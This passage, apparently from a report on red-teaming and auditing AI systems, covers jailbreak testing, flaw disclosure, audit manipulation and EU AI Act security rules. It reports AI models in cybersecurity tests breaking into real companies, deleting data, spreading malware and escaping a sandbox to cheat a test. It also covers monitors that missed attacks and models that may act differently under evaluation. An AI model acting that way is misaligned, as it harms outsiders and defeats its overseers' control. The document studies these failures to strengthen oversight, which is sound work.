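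The calculation is easy to misuse. If the 300 attempts were really 30 prompts sent ten times each, and every prompt always gave the same result, the testers would have only 30 independent results and a limit of about 9.5%. But sending each prompt only once can miss failures, because replies vary. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) found, in a follow-up exercise on data leaks, that an app could protect its data against a prompt one time and reveal it in response to the same prompt another time. It is best to use many different prompts and repeat each of them. The limit also covers only the failures that graders notice. If graders catch 80% of failures, the 1% limit rises to roughly 1.2%.

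More importantly, the limit applies only to attacks like the ones in the sample. In the 2026 exercise, a participant needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to get protected data out of one app in English, while a simple question in Khmer worked at once. A clean result in English would have provided no assurance that Khmer speakers' data was safe.

The calculation does not cover an attacker who adapts. Such an attacker modifies attempts that nearly worked, so the attempts are neither independent nor similar to the testers' 300. For example, the two-stage version of Anthropic's weapons filter did better against paid testers than against the outside experts who then found universal jailbreaks for it. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a language model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. They conclude that the realistic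 aim is to make an attack take more effort than it is worth. On that view, the lender should report the failure rate along with how many hours skilled attackers needed for their first success, or spent without one.

### Does red-teaming inform anyone?

Feffer and colleagues argue that offering red-teaming as the answer to every risk "verges on security theater", a display that reassures people without protecting them much. They examined six exercises from public reports, on models including GPT-4 and Claude 2. All six exposed harmful behaviour, yet none led developers to decide against releasing the model. Only three published examples of what the testers had found, and none gave the full cost. Outsiders often could not tell whether the developers had dealt with the problems.

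The lack of cancelled releases is weak evidence by itself, since a developer can fix a flaw and then release the model. The secrecy about fixes is a more serious complaint. Feffer and colleagues also identify an incentive problem: internal teams may never recommend blocking a release, while external teams usually lack the power to block one.

Large numbers of testers can also be misleading. At one of the six exercises, held at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, 2,244 participants had over 17,000 conversations with eight models, according to the technology news site OODA Loop. That is an average of fewer than eight conversations per participant.

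Even so, Feffer and colleagues found that each exercise revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They dispute what companies and governments claim for red-teaming, and they offer a list of questions to improve how exercises are planned and reported.

Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge the scepticism and draw on more than 80 operations covering over 100 products to answer it. They say that benchmarks compare models on harms people have already defined, while red teams look for harms nobody has defined yet. They also say that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete, and recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair. This is a good defence of red-teaming as a way to find problems, but it implies that red-teaming can't certify a system. It also does little to answer the complaint about secrecy, since only one of the paper's five case studies,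 about outdated video software, explains what the product team changed.

More recent criticism is about who and what the tests leave out. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that current practice focuses too narrowly on technical flaws in models. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), which draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public events, asks who gets to define bad behaviour, and whether the public is being protected or used as a resource. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) proposes exercises that include public bodies, partly because companies that build on someone else's model, which could well include the lender, may be unable or unwilling to test it properly.

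Public involvement doesn't guarantee that results will be published, however. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, about 40 researchers at a NIST exercise in Virginia found 139 new ways to make leading AI systems misbehave, but NIST never published the findings. An unpublished exercise may help the developers who took part, but it doesn't help a hospital or bank choose a model.

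### Looking after testers

Red-teamers may spend days reading abuse or descriptions of self-harm that they have deliberately provoked. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that teams need mental health support and procedures that let people stop when they have to. Testing for discrimination adds a difficulty because the people quickest to recognise a slur are often those it targets. The lender could let testers decline a category without losing pay. Language models can also take over some of the reading. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the models grade simple cases such as hate speech well but are less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine.

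Testers also need legal protection. Testers hired by the lender have permission to attack the chatbot, but independent researchers usually don't. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, reports that leading companies' terms of service prohibit outside research on safety and trustworthiness, so researchers risk bans or legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish good-faith research.

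In the United States, people who look for security flaws have more legal protection than people who look for unfairness. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would stop seeking criminal charges against good-faith security researchers under the main anti-hacking law. But a lawyer at HackerOne, which runs rewards programmes for finding flaws, says this doesn't necessarily cover all AI research (CyberScoop, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy thinks copyright law probably still forbids researchers to break digital locks for any purpose other than security. Someone checking a model for racial bias could therefore run a legal risk that someone checking it for data theft would not. Researchers are asking for a copyright exemption in the review that opened in 2026, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026).

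Companies can fill part of the gap themselves. HackerOne (2026) announced a standard safe harbour for AI research in January. A company that adopts it promises not to take legal action over good-faith testing, and to support researchers if someone else takes legal action against them over authorised work. Adoption is voluntary, and the promise does not bind prosecutors. The lender could adopt it at little cost, provided researchers test with invented customers.

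### Reporting a flaw

Security researchers have a well-established custom, called coordinated disclosure, of telling the maker about a flaw privately, allowing time for a fix and then publishing. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposed extending this to other kinds of machine learning flaws, such as bias. Researchers often don't know where to send a report, though. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems and found that only three accepted anonymous reports. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only one system gave guidance on sexual images of children, which a tester may produce by accident and which it may be a crime to pass on for any reason. Longpre and colleagues built a single form that can send one report to several developers and databases at once. It accepts any flaw, including harmful behaviour that involves no attacker, so testers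 can also use it to report unfairness.

Jailbreaks are often harder to report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, say that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete way to report them. Both companies require a confidentiality agreement for jailbreaks that concern weapons, and Anthropic's covers even flaws it has already fixed. The companies also grade the reports themselves, against criteria that researchers can't see. Barton-Cooper sent another developer, SpaceXAI, evidence of a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and received only an automated reply. Both writers work for organisations that do this kind of research and would gain from better terms, but they quote the agreements directly. They also note that Anthropic accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks without a confidentiality agreement, so more open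 terms are evidently possible. They propose an independent clearing house to grade reports, alert every affected developer and set a date for publication.

The case for delaying publication depends on the flaw. Publishing a method for getting weapons advice could help someone kill people, so researchers have good reason to withhold the details, perhaps permanently. If a lender's chatbot discourages one group from applying, hardly anyone could exploit that knowledge, and customers lose out every day it continues. A researcher who found this would be justified in giving the lender a few weeks to fix it before publishing, rather than several months.

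### What testers owe outsiders

In 2026, several security tests harmed organisations that had no part in them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. In each test, a model had to retrieve hidden information from an invented target. It was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but someone had left the connection open by mistake. One model attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published malicious software that was installed on 15 outside systems. A third broke into a company's systems but stopped when it recognised that they were real.

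Gold (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, reports that a Meta model got into another company's systems after the same testing firm, Irregular, made the same kind of error. OpenAI's models escaped from a secure test environment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test (Fortune, 2026). Correct settings, which would have prevented the Anthropic and Meta incidents, were not enough to stop OpenAI's models.

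The organisations affected had not agreed to any of this, and some knew nothing about it for months. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest of the first three incidents to April. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure, found the three incidents the next day and sent notices on 27 July. The two organisations it had reached by the end of the month had not detected the intrusions. The fourth incident, from January, was discovered only in August because the first search had missed some records.

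Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure, because the models appeared to believe that everything they encountered was simulated. By September it put more of the blame on the models' behaviour and said it should not have relied so heavily on their statements about what they believed. A tester should therefore warn the people affected before working out the cause, and label any early explanation as provisional.

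A red team's first duty to outsiders is to keep its tests from affecting them. Anthropic now asks firms that test its unreleased models without the usual cyber safeguards to check before every evaluation that the environment is sealed and the task can be solved, since a model given an impossible task tends to look for a solution outside the environment. Prompts should state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims that may turn out to be false. A monitor should be able to stop a run that goes out of bounds. It needs to check what the model does as well as what it writes, because one of Anthropic's newer monitors accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and missed the attack when tested on the Mythos 5 records.

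If a test reaches someone outside, the tester should tell them at once what the test accessed, delete anything it copied and pay for the repairs. It should be clear in advance who will do this. Meta attributed its incident to Irregular's error, whereas Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. Anthropic's approach is fairer to the victim, who has no contract with either company and no way of knowing which one made the mistake. Anthropic has also given METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to investigate, which matters because the victims can't inspect the records themselves.

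The lender's tests are less dangerous, but an agent that handles applications could still email a real person or disclose a real file. The red team should use invented applicants and an email system that delivers nothing, with no live connection to credit agencies. This makes the test less realistic, so the team should list the connections it left out as untested.

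## Auditing an organisation that controls the evidence

When a red team lists what it left untested, outsiders have only the lender's word that the list is complete. An auditor is meant to give them stronger assurance, but almost everything the auditor examines also comes from the lender, which wants a good result. Volkswagen exploited this kind of weakness by building cars that recognised an emissions test and met the limits only during the test.

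### What different kinds of access can establish

| Access | What the auditor can establish | How the company could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | What the company promised, which tests it says it ran and who was responsible | By describing a process that staff don't follow |
| Sample of past decisions | Approval and error rates for each group | By choosing a flattering sample or altering records |
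| Queries | How the model treats cases the auditor invents, such as two applicants who differ only in sex | By answering from a different model |
| Model internals, such as weights and training code | Whether the model reproduces past decisions, and which inputs do the most damage | By handing over a model it doesn't use |
| Company records and staff | What the company knew, whether employees override the model and whether other systems exist | By coaching witnesses or not keeping records |

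Auditors with more technical access to a model still need other kinds of access. By querying a lender's model, they can find that it treats two otherwise identical applicants differently, but they can't calculate the lender's disparate impact ratio, which depends on who actually applied. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors also need a model's internals, partly because they can then search for failures much more efficiently. But even the weights won't show that a manager routinely overrules the model.

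The best check on the lender combines several kinds of access. The auditor reruns the month's 2,000 applications through the model and compares the results with the letters applicants received. A mismatch means the lender used another model or someone overrode this one, and the auditor would need change logs or interviews to find out which.

Interviews are also useful in audits of language models. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the evaluator METR drew on internal documents, written answers and conversations with staff.

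### Testing whether a sample is representative

An organisation can mislead an auditor about how its model decides by giving a false explanation, or about what the model decided by hand-picking a sample. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* studies a company that holds all the data and gives an auditor only a sample, from which the auditor calculates the disparate impact ratio. A supervisor, such as a banking regulator, can demand the full data and check whether the sample represents it.

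Suppose a dishonest lender's true approval rates are 50% and 32%, a ratio of 0.64, but it supplies a sample in which they are 50% and 40%, so the auditor calculates 0.8. The supervisor could use four measures to compare the sample with the full data:

- **Kolmogorov–Smirnov** finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which show the share of records at or below each value. For a yes-or-no decision, the gap is simply the difference in approval rates, here 8 points for the second group.
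- **Wasserstein distance** treats the two sets of records as piles of earth and measures the least work needed to reshape one into the other. Incomes that are $5,000 too high therefore count for more than incomes that are $50 too high.
- **Kullback–Leibler divergence** measures how surprising the sample would be if it came from the full data. It becomes infinite if the sample contains a kind of record that the full data lack, so it is good at catching invented applicants.
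- **Maximum mean discrepancy** compares how similar records are within each set with how similar they are across the two. It can detect odd combinations, such as too many young high earners in a sample that has the right number of young people and the right number of high earners.

Even an honestly drawn sample differs a little from the full data, so for most of the tests the supervisor draws many random samples of the same size and measures how far each is from the full data. The supervisor rejects the company's sample if it is further away than 95% of the random ones.

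Sample size largely determines whether this works. The dishonest lender's sample has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.007, counting only group and decision:

| Files in the sample | 95% of honest samples score below | Result for the lender's sample |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.018 | Passes |
| 400 | 0.008 | Passes narrowly |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | Fails |

*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* ran seven tests on data from seven standard datasets. Six of the tests used three of the measures, in two versions each, and the seventh was Kolmogorov–Smirnov. For each dataset, the paper searched for the fairest-looking sample that none of the tests would reject.

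| Dataset | True ratio | Best undetected ratio, 10% sample | Best undetected ratio, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census income) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Public health coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | None |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

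The tests would have stopped a company from presenting the Adult data as fair, since even 0.54 is far below the usual minimum of 0.8. On the income and travel data, the company started closer to 0.8 and needed smaller changes. The bank fraud result is more worrying because the true ratio was only 0.35. About 1% of cases in that dataset are positive, so a sample of 2,000 contains roughly 20 of them, and moving a few changes the ratio greatly. An auditor should therefore check the number of favourable decisions for each group in the sample, as well as the number of records.

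These figures come from a determined company that knew which tests it faced, tried 100 samples at each setting and kept the best. A less careful company would do worse. The tests also easily caught methods that altered individual people's characteristics.

The auditor should pick the sample, because a company can gain from choosing it even without falsifying any records. If the lender with a ratio of 0.64 draws 100 files at random from each group, the sample will reach the passing ratio of 0.8 about 9% of the time. If the lender draws ten such samples and submits the best, its chance of passing rises to about 60%. With 200 files from each group, a single sample passes about 2% of the time, and with 500 it almost never does.

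Combining tests also helps, because a sample built to pass one test often fails another. But it can lead to false accusations: if seven independent tests each reject 5% of honest samples, about 30% of honest companies will fail at least one. The real figure would be lower because the tests overlap, but the supervisor should still set the thresholds so that the whole set rejects only 5% of honest samples.

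A supervisor with the full data could skip the tests and calculate the true ratio of 0.64. The tests are more useful for showing that the company misled its auditor, which *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* treats as a separate wrong, and for deterring companies from doing so. They can't help if the full data are false. A lender that deleted 200 refused applicants before anyone asked for its data would supply a sample that matched its records.

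### Audits designed to resist manipulation

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, call an audit manipulation-proof if all models consistent with the answers the auditor has seen have nearly the same fairness score. A company that keeps those answers the same then gains little by changing its model after the audit. This standard is demanding because, as Verma and colleagues showed, a random sample can estimate the present model's fairness accurately and still leave the company free to change its other decisions.

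An auditor can remove much of a lender's freedom to alter or select the records of past decisions. Each evening, the lender could send the supervisor a cryptographic fingerprint of the day's decision log. The fingerprint reveals nothing about applicants, but it would no longer match if anyone edited the log. When the audit begins, the auditor picks files at random, and the lender must produce them exactly as they were.

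The fingerprint proves only that the log hasn't changed, so the auditor also needs evidence from outside the lender. A credit agency knows how many checks the lender requested. If it counts 2,000 and the log contains 1,800 applications, the auditor should ask about the other 200. The auditor could also write to a few dozen applicants to check whether the log records their income and the decision correctly.

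To check future decisions, the auditor can submit test applications through the ordinary website, where the lender can't tell them from real ones. False applications may be illegal without the supervisor's permission, and they waste staff time, so the method suits occasional checks better than a large survey.

### Proving which model gave an answer

An auditor who tests a model through queries also needs to know that customers get the same model. Cryptography can now partly verify this for large language models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that uses a type of proof called a zkSNARK. The provider first publishes a commitment, which fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It then sends each answer with a proof that those weights produced it, and anyone can check the proof without seeing the model.

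Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that FlashProve can produce proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model, at 110 tokens a second on one H100 chip. At that rate, proving a 550-token answer takes five seconds. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times ordinary use.

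Few companies would pay to prove every answer, but an auditor can check a random sample. Suppose a company records all its answers, and the auditor then picks 300 at random and asks for proof that the declared model produced them. If the company had used a different model for 1% of its answers, the auditor would have a 95% chance of picking at least one that the company couldn't prove. Proving one answer in 1,000 would add about 7% to 10% to the company's computing bill.

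Special hardware is an option that requires less computation. Some processors can run a model in a protected area and sign a statement about which software is loaded there. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek et al., 2025) found that this protection slowed text processing on H100 chips by 4% to 8%. But auditors must trust the chip. In October 2025, a research team published an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which limits a distant criminal, but an audited company often has the machine in its own building.

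Neither method shows that the model is fair, or that the company told the truth about its inputs. A lender could feed the approved model a false income and still prove that the model refused the applicant. If the model is a simple scorecard, the lender could instead give the auditor a copy. Proofs are most useful when the weights are too valuable or dangerous to hand over.

### New York City's hiring law

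In July 2023, New York City began enforcing the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tool every year. The auditor calculates a version of the disparate impact ratio by sex and by race or ethnicity, and the employer publishes a summary. The law doesn't require the tool to reach any particular ratio.

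Few employers published anything in the law's early months. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. The law covers only tools that play a large enough part in a decision, and employers largely judge that for themselves. An outsider who finds no report therefore can't tell whether the employer broke the law, used no such tool or decided that its tool didn't count.

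Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion could also explain these results, since an employer with a bad result could decide that the law did not cover its tool.

Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 people in the auditing profession and concluded that the law had not established an effective auditing regime. The interviewees described difficulty getting data and disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

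Enforcement depended mainly on complaints, but rejected applicants seldom know that software ranked them, so they are poorly placed to complain. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's consumer agency had received only two complaints in about two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

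The law created a small market for audits and made public some figures that employers had never published, but there is little evidence that it made hiring fairer. A stronger version would require every large employer to declare which tools it uses, including those it considers exempt, and let the city choose some of them to inspect.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Companies that build the most capable language models have begun to let outsiders review their claims about much larger risks. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models, the models' raw reasoning and non-public information. METR's later work on Anthropic shows how much the terms of access affect what an auditor can find and publish.

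In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because its models had broken into real systems. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is an assurance case with eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that unknown severe misalignment is unlikely and that safeguards would probably limit much of the harm.

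On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which the reviewers call relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of the report, which gave them Anthropic's account of its evidence in more detail than the public received, but not the evidence itself.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026, but their main reason was different: the models' capabilities were limited. They put much less weight on the safeguards and the alignment training. Their agreement is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because it could lapse when Anthropic builds a more capable model, even if nothing else changes.

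They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. This is a serious criticism of any audit evidence, because if a company would have reported "low" whether the risk was low or high, its report is little evidence that the risk is low.

Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public also led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold some of the details, since a public list of gaps in the monitoring could end up in the training data of the models being monitored. But people who read only the public version would have thought the monitoring was better than it was. An auditor can correct that impression without publishing the gaps by saying whether the withheld evidence makes the monitoring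 look stronger or weaker.

METR had found fault with Anthropic's earlier reports too. It reviewed the February report's section on automated research and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low (METR, 2026). In its March review of a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) worried most about evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises a test and may behave differently because of it. Volkswagen's cars also behaved differently under test, but a model might do so without anyone at the company intending it.

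### More access, less to publish

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. Six of them now work in its offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can't veto what they publish, though it can require them to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Jurkovic and colleagues had begun their review under older terms.

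| METR's work, 2026 | What METR had | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| September, test of Claude Mythos 5.1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days of access to the model | Could review and edit the summary |
| October, review of the misalignment section | The internal report only | Could veto or redact, but made no redactions |
| November, assessment of AI's effect on Anthropic's research | The private report and extensive other non-public data | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence |

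In the November work, better access came with limits on what METR could publish. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely and listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know how much is missing. They still have to trust METR's interpretation of the missing evidence, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

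METR's access let it reach a finding that the public report could not have supported. Anthropic had written in August that its models had not reached its threshold for accelerating AI research, though it was less confident than before. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A disagreement like this justifies the effort of an audit, because Anthropic had set the threshold, held the data and judged the result itself.

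Preparing evidence for an outsider can also reveal what a company has missed. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for break-ins by its models. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff collecting material for METR then found transcripts that the search had missed, including the fourth incident. The company next searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

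An auditor can't check a search like that with a random sample, which works for common events such as loan refusals. If there were only four incidents in 481 million transcripts, a sample of 10,000 random transcripts would have about one chance in 12,000 of including any of them. The auditor would do better to hide realistic examples among the records and see how many the search finds. This test matters especially here because the search relied on a Claude model to judge the conduct of Claude models.

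### Independence, confidentiality and cost

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, among other things, and shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess. METR tested Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, so it had no fee to lose by being critical.

Evaluators can have social as well as financial ties to the companies they assess. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the commentator SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario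 Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

Gyges is right about authority, but the charge that METR isn't meaningfully independent is harder to reconcile with its reviews. METR twice said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and the second time Anthropic could have blocked publication but didn't. An auditor trying to please the company would have written something milder. Still, even an unused veto can influence a review, because reviewers may soften a draft in advance and readers can't see what they left out. Dropping the veto was therefore a real improvement.

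The point about staffing is also strong. If six people each read one transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year, they would get through 720,000, or 0.15% of those that Anthropic searched. They therefore have to use automated tools, quite possibly the company's own. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Other evaluators can't repeat six people's judgment of documents that nobody else is allowed to see.

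Confidentiality is easier for the lender to manage. Its auditor needs applicants' financial records, but the published result can be a few rates and ratios. A bank regulator checking the audit could see the same files under the same duty of secrecy. The lender has much less reason than an AI developer to hide how its model works, so an auditor should be suspicious if the lender redacts most of the evidence.

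The best evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from environmental regulation. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there normally hired their own auditors, who systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was typically higher. For a randomly chosen set of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then cut their pollution.

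The same arrangement could work for lending, although pollution is easier to measure than fairness and a second team can return to a chimney more easily than to a model that has changed. A regulator could charge every lender a small levy, pay auditors from it at a fixed rate, and assign them by lot. It could also have a different firm repeat one audit in ten using the same committed logs. Each lender would probably pay more than it does for an auditor it chooses itself, and it could no longer choose one that already knows its systems.

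## What standards and laws require

An auditor needs criteria for judging a system. If the invented lender operated in the European Union, the EU's AI Act would supply some of them, because it treats software that scores people's creditworthiness as high-risk and requires high-risk systems to resist attack. In the United States, guidance on AI security is mostly voluntary.

### Article 15, clause by clause

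The Act's main security duty is in Article 15. Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life, so the lender can't test its model only at launch.

Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy and robustness, but doesn't mention cybersecurity. Paragraph 3 requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it.

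Paragraph 4 covers robustness, meaning resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and suggests backups as one solution. It also contains the article's only mention of bias: developers of systems that keep learning after release must reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later decisions. This could happen if the lender retrained its model only on people it had approved.

Paragraph 5 requires high-risk systems to resist unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to change a system's use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, a system's defences must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control poisoned data, poisoned components such as a pre-trained model, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. Prompt injection isn't on this list, but the list is not exhaustive.

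Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers accidents in paragraph 4 and attacks in paragraph 5. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), conclude that both paragraphs require resilience against disruptions to performance. On that reading, the requirements apply more clearly to an attack that lowers overall accuracy than to one that harms a single group without lowering it.

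Paragraph 5 probably covers the broker's employee, who changes the model's outputs by editing applications without permission. The lender could argue that the employee exploited weak controls on its files rather than a vulnerability in the AI system. The paragraph doesn't cover a lender that doctors its own evidence, because the lender isn't a third party. The Act deals with that separately, through fines for giving authorities misleading information.

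### Who must comply, and how they show it

Most duties fall on the provider, whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into use under its own name. A company that uses the system is a deployer, with lighter duties such as following the instructions and monitoring the results. A lender that builds its own scoring model is both provider and deployer. If the lender buys the model, the seller has to meet Article 15.

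Providers of credit-scoring systems assess their own compliance with the Act. They write technical documentation, sign a declaration of conformity and register the system in an EU database. Only some other systems, such as certain kinds of face recognition, require an outside body to take part. The provider of a credit-scoring system therefore controls the evidence and is also the first to judge whether the system complies, although a supervisor can demand the documents later.

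A provider can more easily show that its system complies with the law by following a harmonised standard. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission then lists them in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities presume that a system that meets such a standard also meets the part of the law the standard covers, but they can still show that it does not.

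A high-risk AI system can also satisfy Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by meeting the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, confirms this. A recital of the AI Act says that the risk assessment for such products should consider poisoning, adversarial attacks and, where relevant, fundamental rights, but recitals guide interpretation and create no duties. This route is new, since the first standard supporting the Cyber Resilience Act appeared only on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

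Under Article 99, a provider that breaks its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms, the maximum is the lower of the two, and the amendment extends this to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million could be fined at most €3 million.

### What "appropriate" leaves open

Article 15 supplies a few of the eight parts that an attack-tested requirement needs. It identifies the properties, roughly describes the attacker and makes the provider responsible. The provider still has to choose the metric, the threshold and the attack budget, so two lenders could both claim an appropriate level of security even if one had planned for an attack with 20 edited files and the other for one with 200.

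Yes-or-no compliance questions make it easier to check that paperwork exists than that a system is secure. *Article 15*, a compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes questions such as whether someone has completed and recorded robustness tests. A lender could answer yes even if its model failed those tests.

The standard prEN 18282, on cybersecurity for AI systems, is meant to fill the gap. The May 2026 draft is intended to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a defence is adequate. It sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each of Article 15's five problems. It also has sections on adversarial testing, assumptions about what the attacker knows, and acceptance criteria.

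The acceptance criteria take up less than a page, judging by the table of contents, so they are unlikely to set numerical thresholds for systems as different as a credit model and a medical scanner. The section on threats specific to generative models is also about a page long, which seems short for systems that read outside documents and act on them. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider can use another and justify the choice in its documentation. That is sensible while the techniques are immature, but it lets the provider decide one more part of how its own system is tested.

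A note in the draft defines cybersecurity risk as the potential for threats to exploit a system's weaknesses and "thereby cause harm to an organization". The introduction also recognises harm to safety, health and fundamental rights. But if the lender's security team worked from the note, it might not count the broker's employee as a risk, even though the employee's edits in the earlier example cost applicants four times as much as they cost the lender.

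### Dates and a missing standard

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before that deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The new dates depend on the kind of system:

- **2 December 2027** for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, hiring and face recognition.
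- **2 August 2028** for AI that is part of a regulated product or is itself one, such as a medical device.

Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. If the lender launched its model on 1 December 2027, Article 15 wouldn't apply to it the next day. It isn't obvious whether routine retraining would count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

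The European Parliament and Council justify the delay mainly by the lack of standards and national authorities. According to a Council of the EU timeline, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, then moved the deadline to August 2026. By October 2025 the European standards bodies were trying to speed up the work. If national members respond positively to a draft AI standard, the bodies can skip the usual formal vote and leave any comments for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The law firm CMS reports that several members of the technical committee warned that the faster process, which also includes a smaller drafting group, could undermine consensus.

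In Germany, the public could comment on prEN 18282 until 15 July 2026, according to the standards body DIN. A later list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité still shows it as under development, along with prEN 18283, a separate standard on bias. Anyone who asked for a test of whether a system stays fair under attack may therefore have to wait for a second edition.

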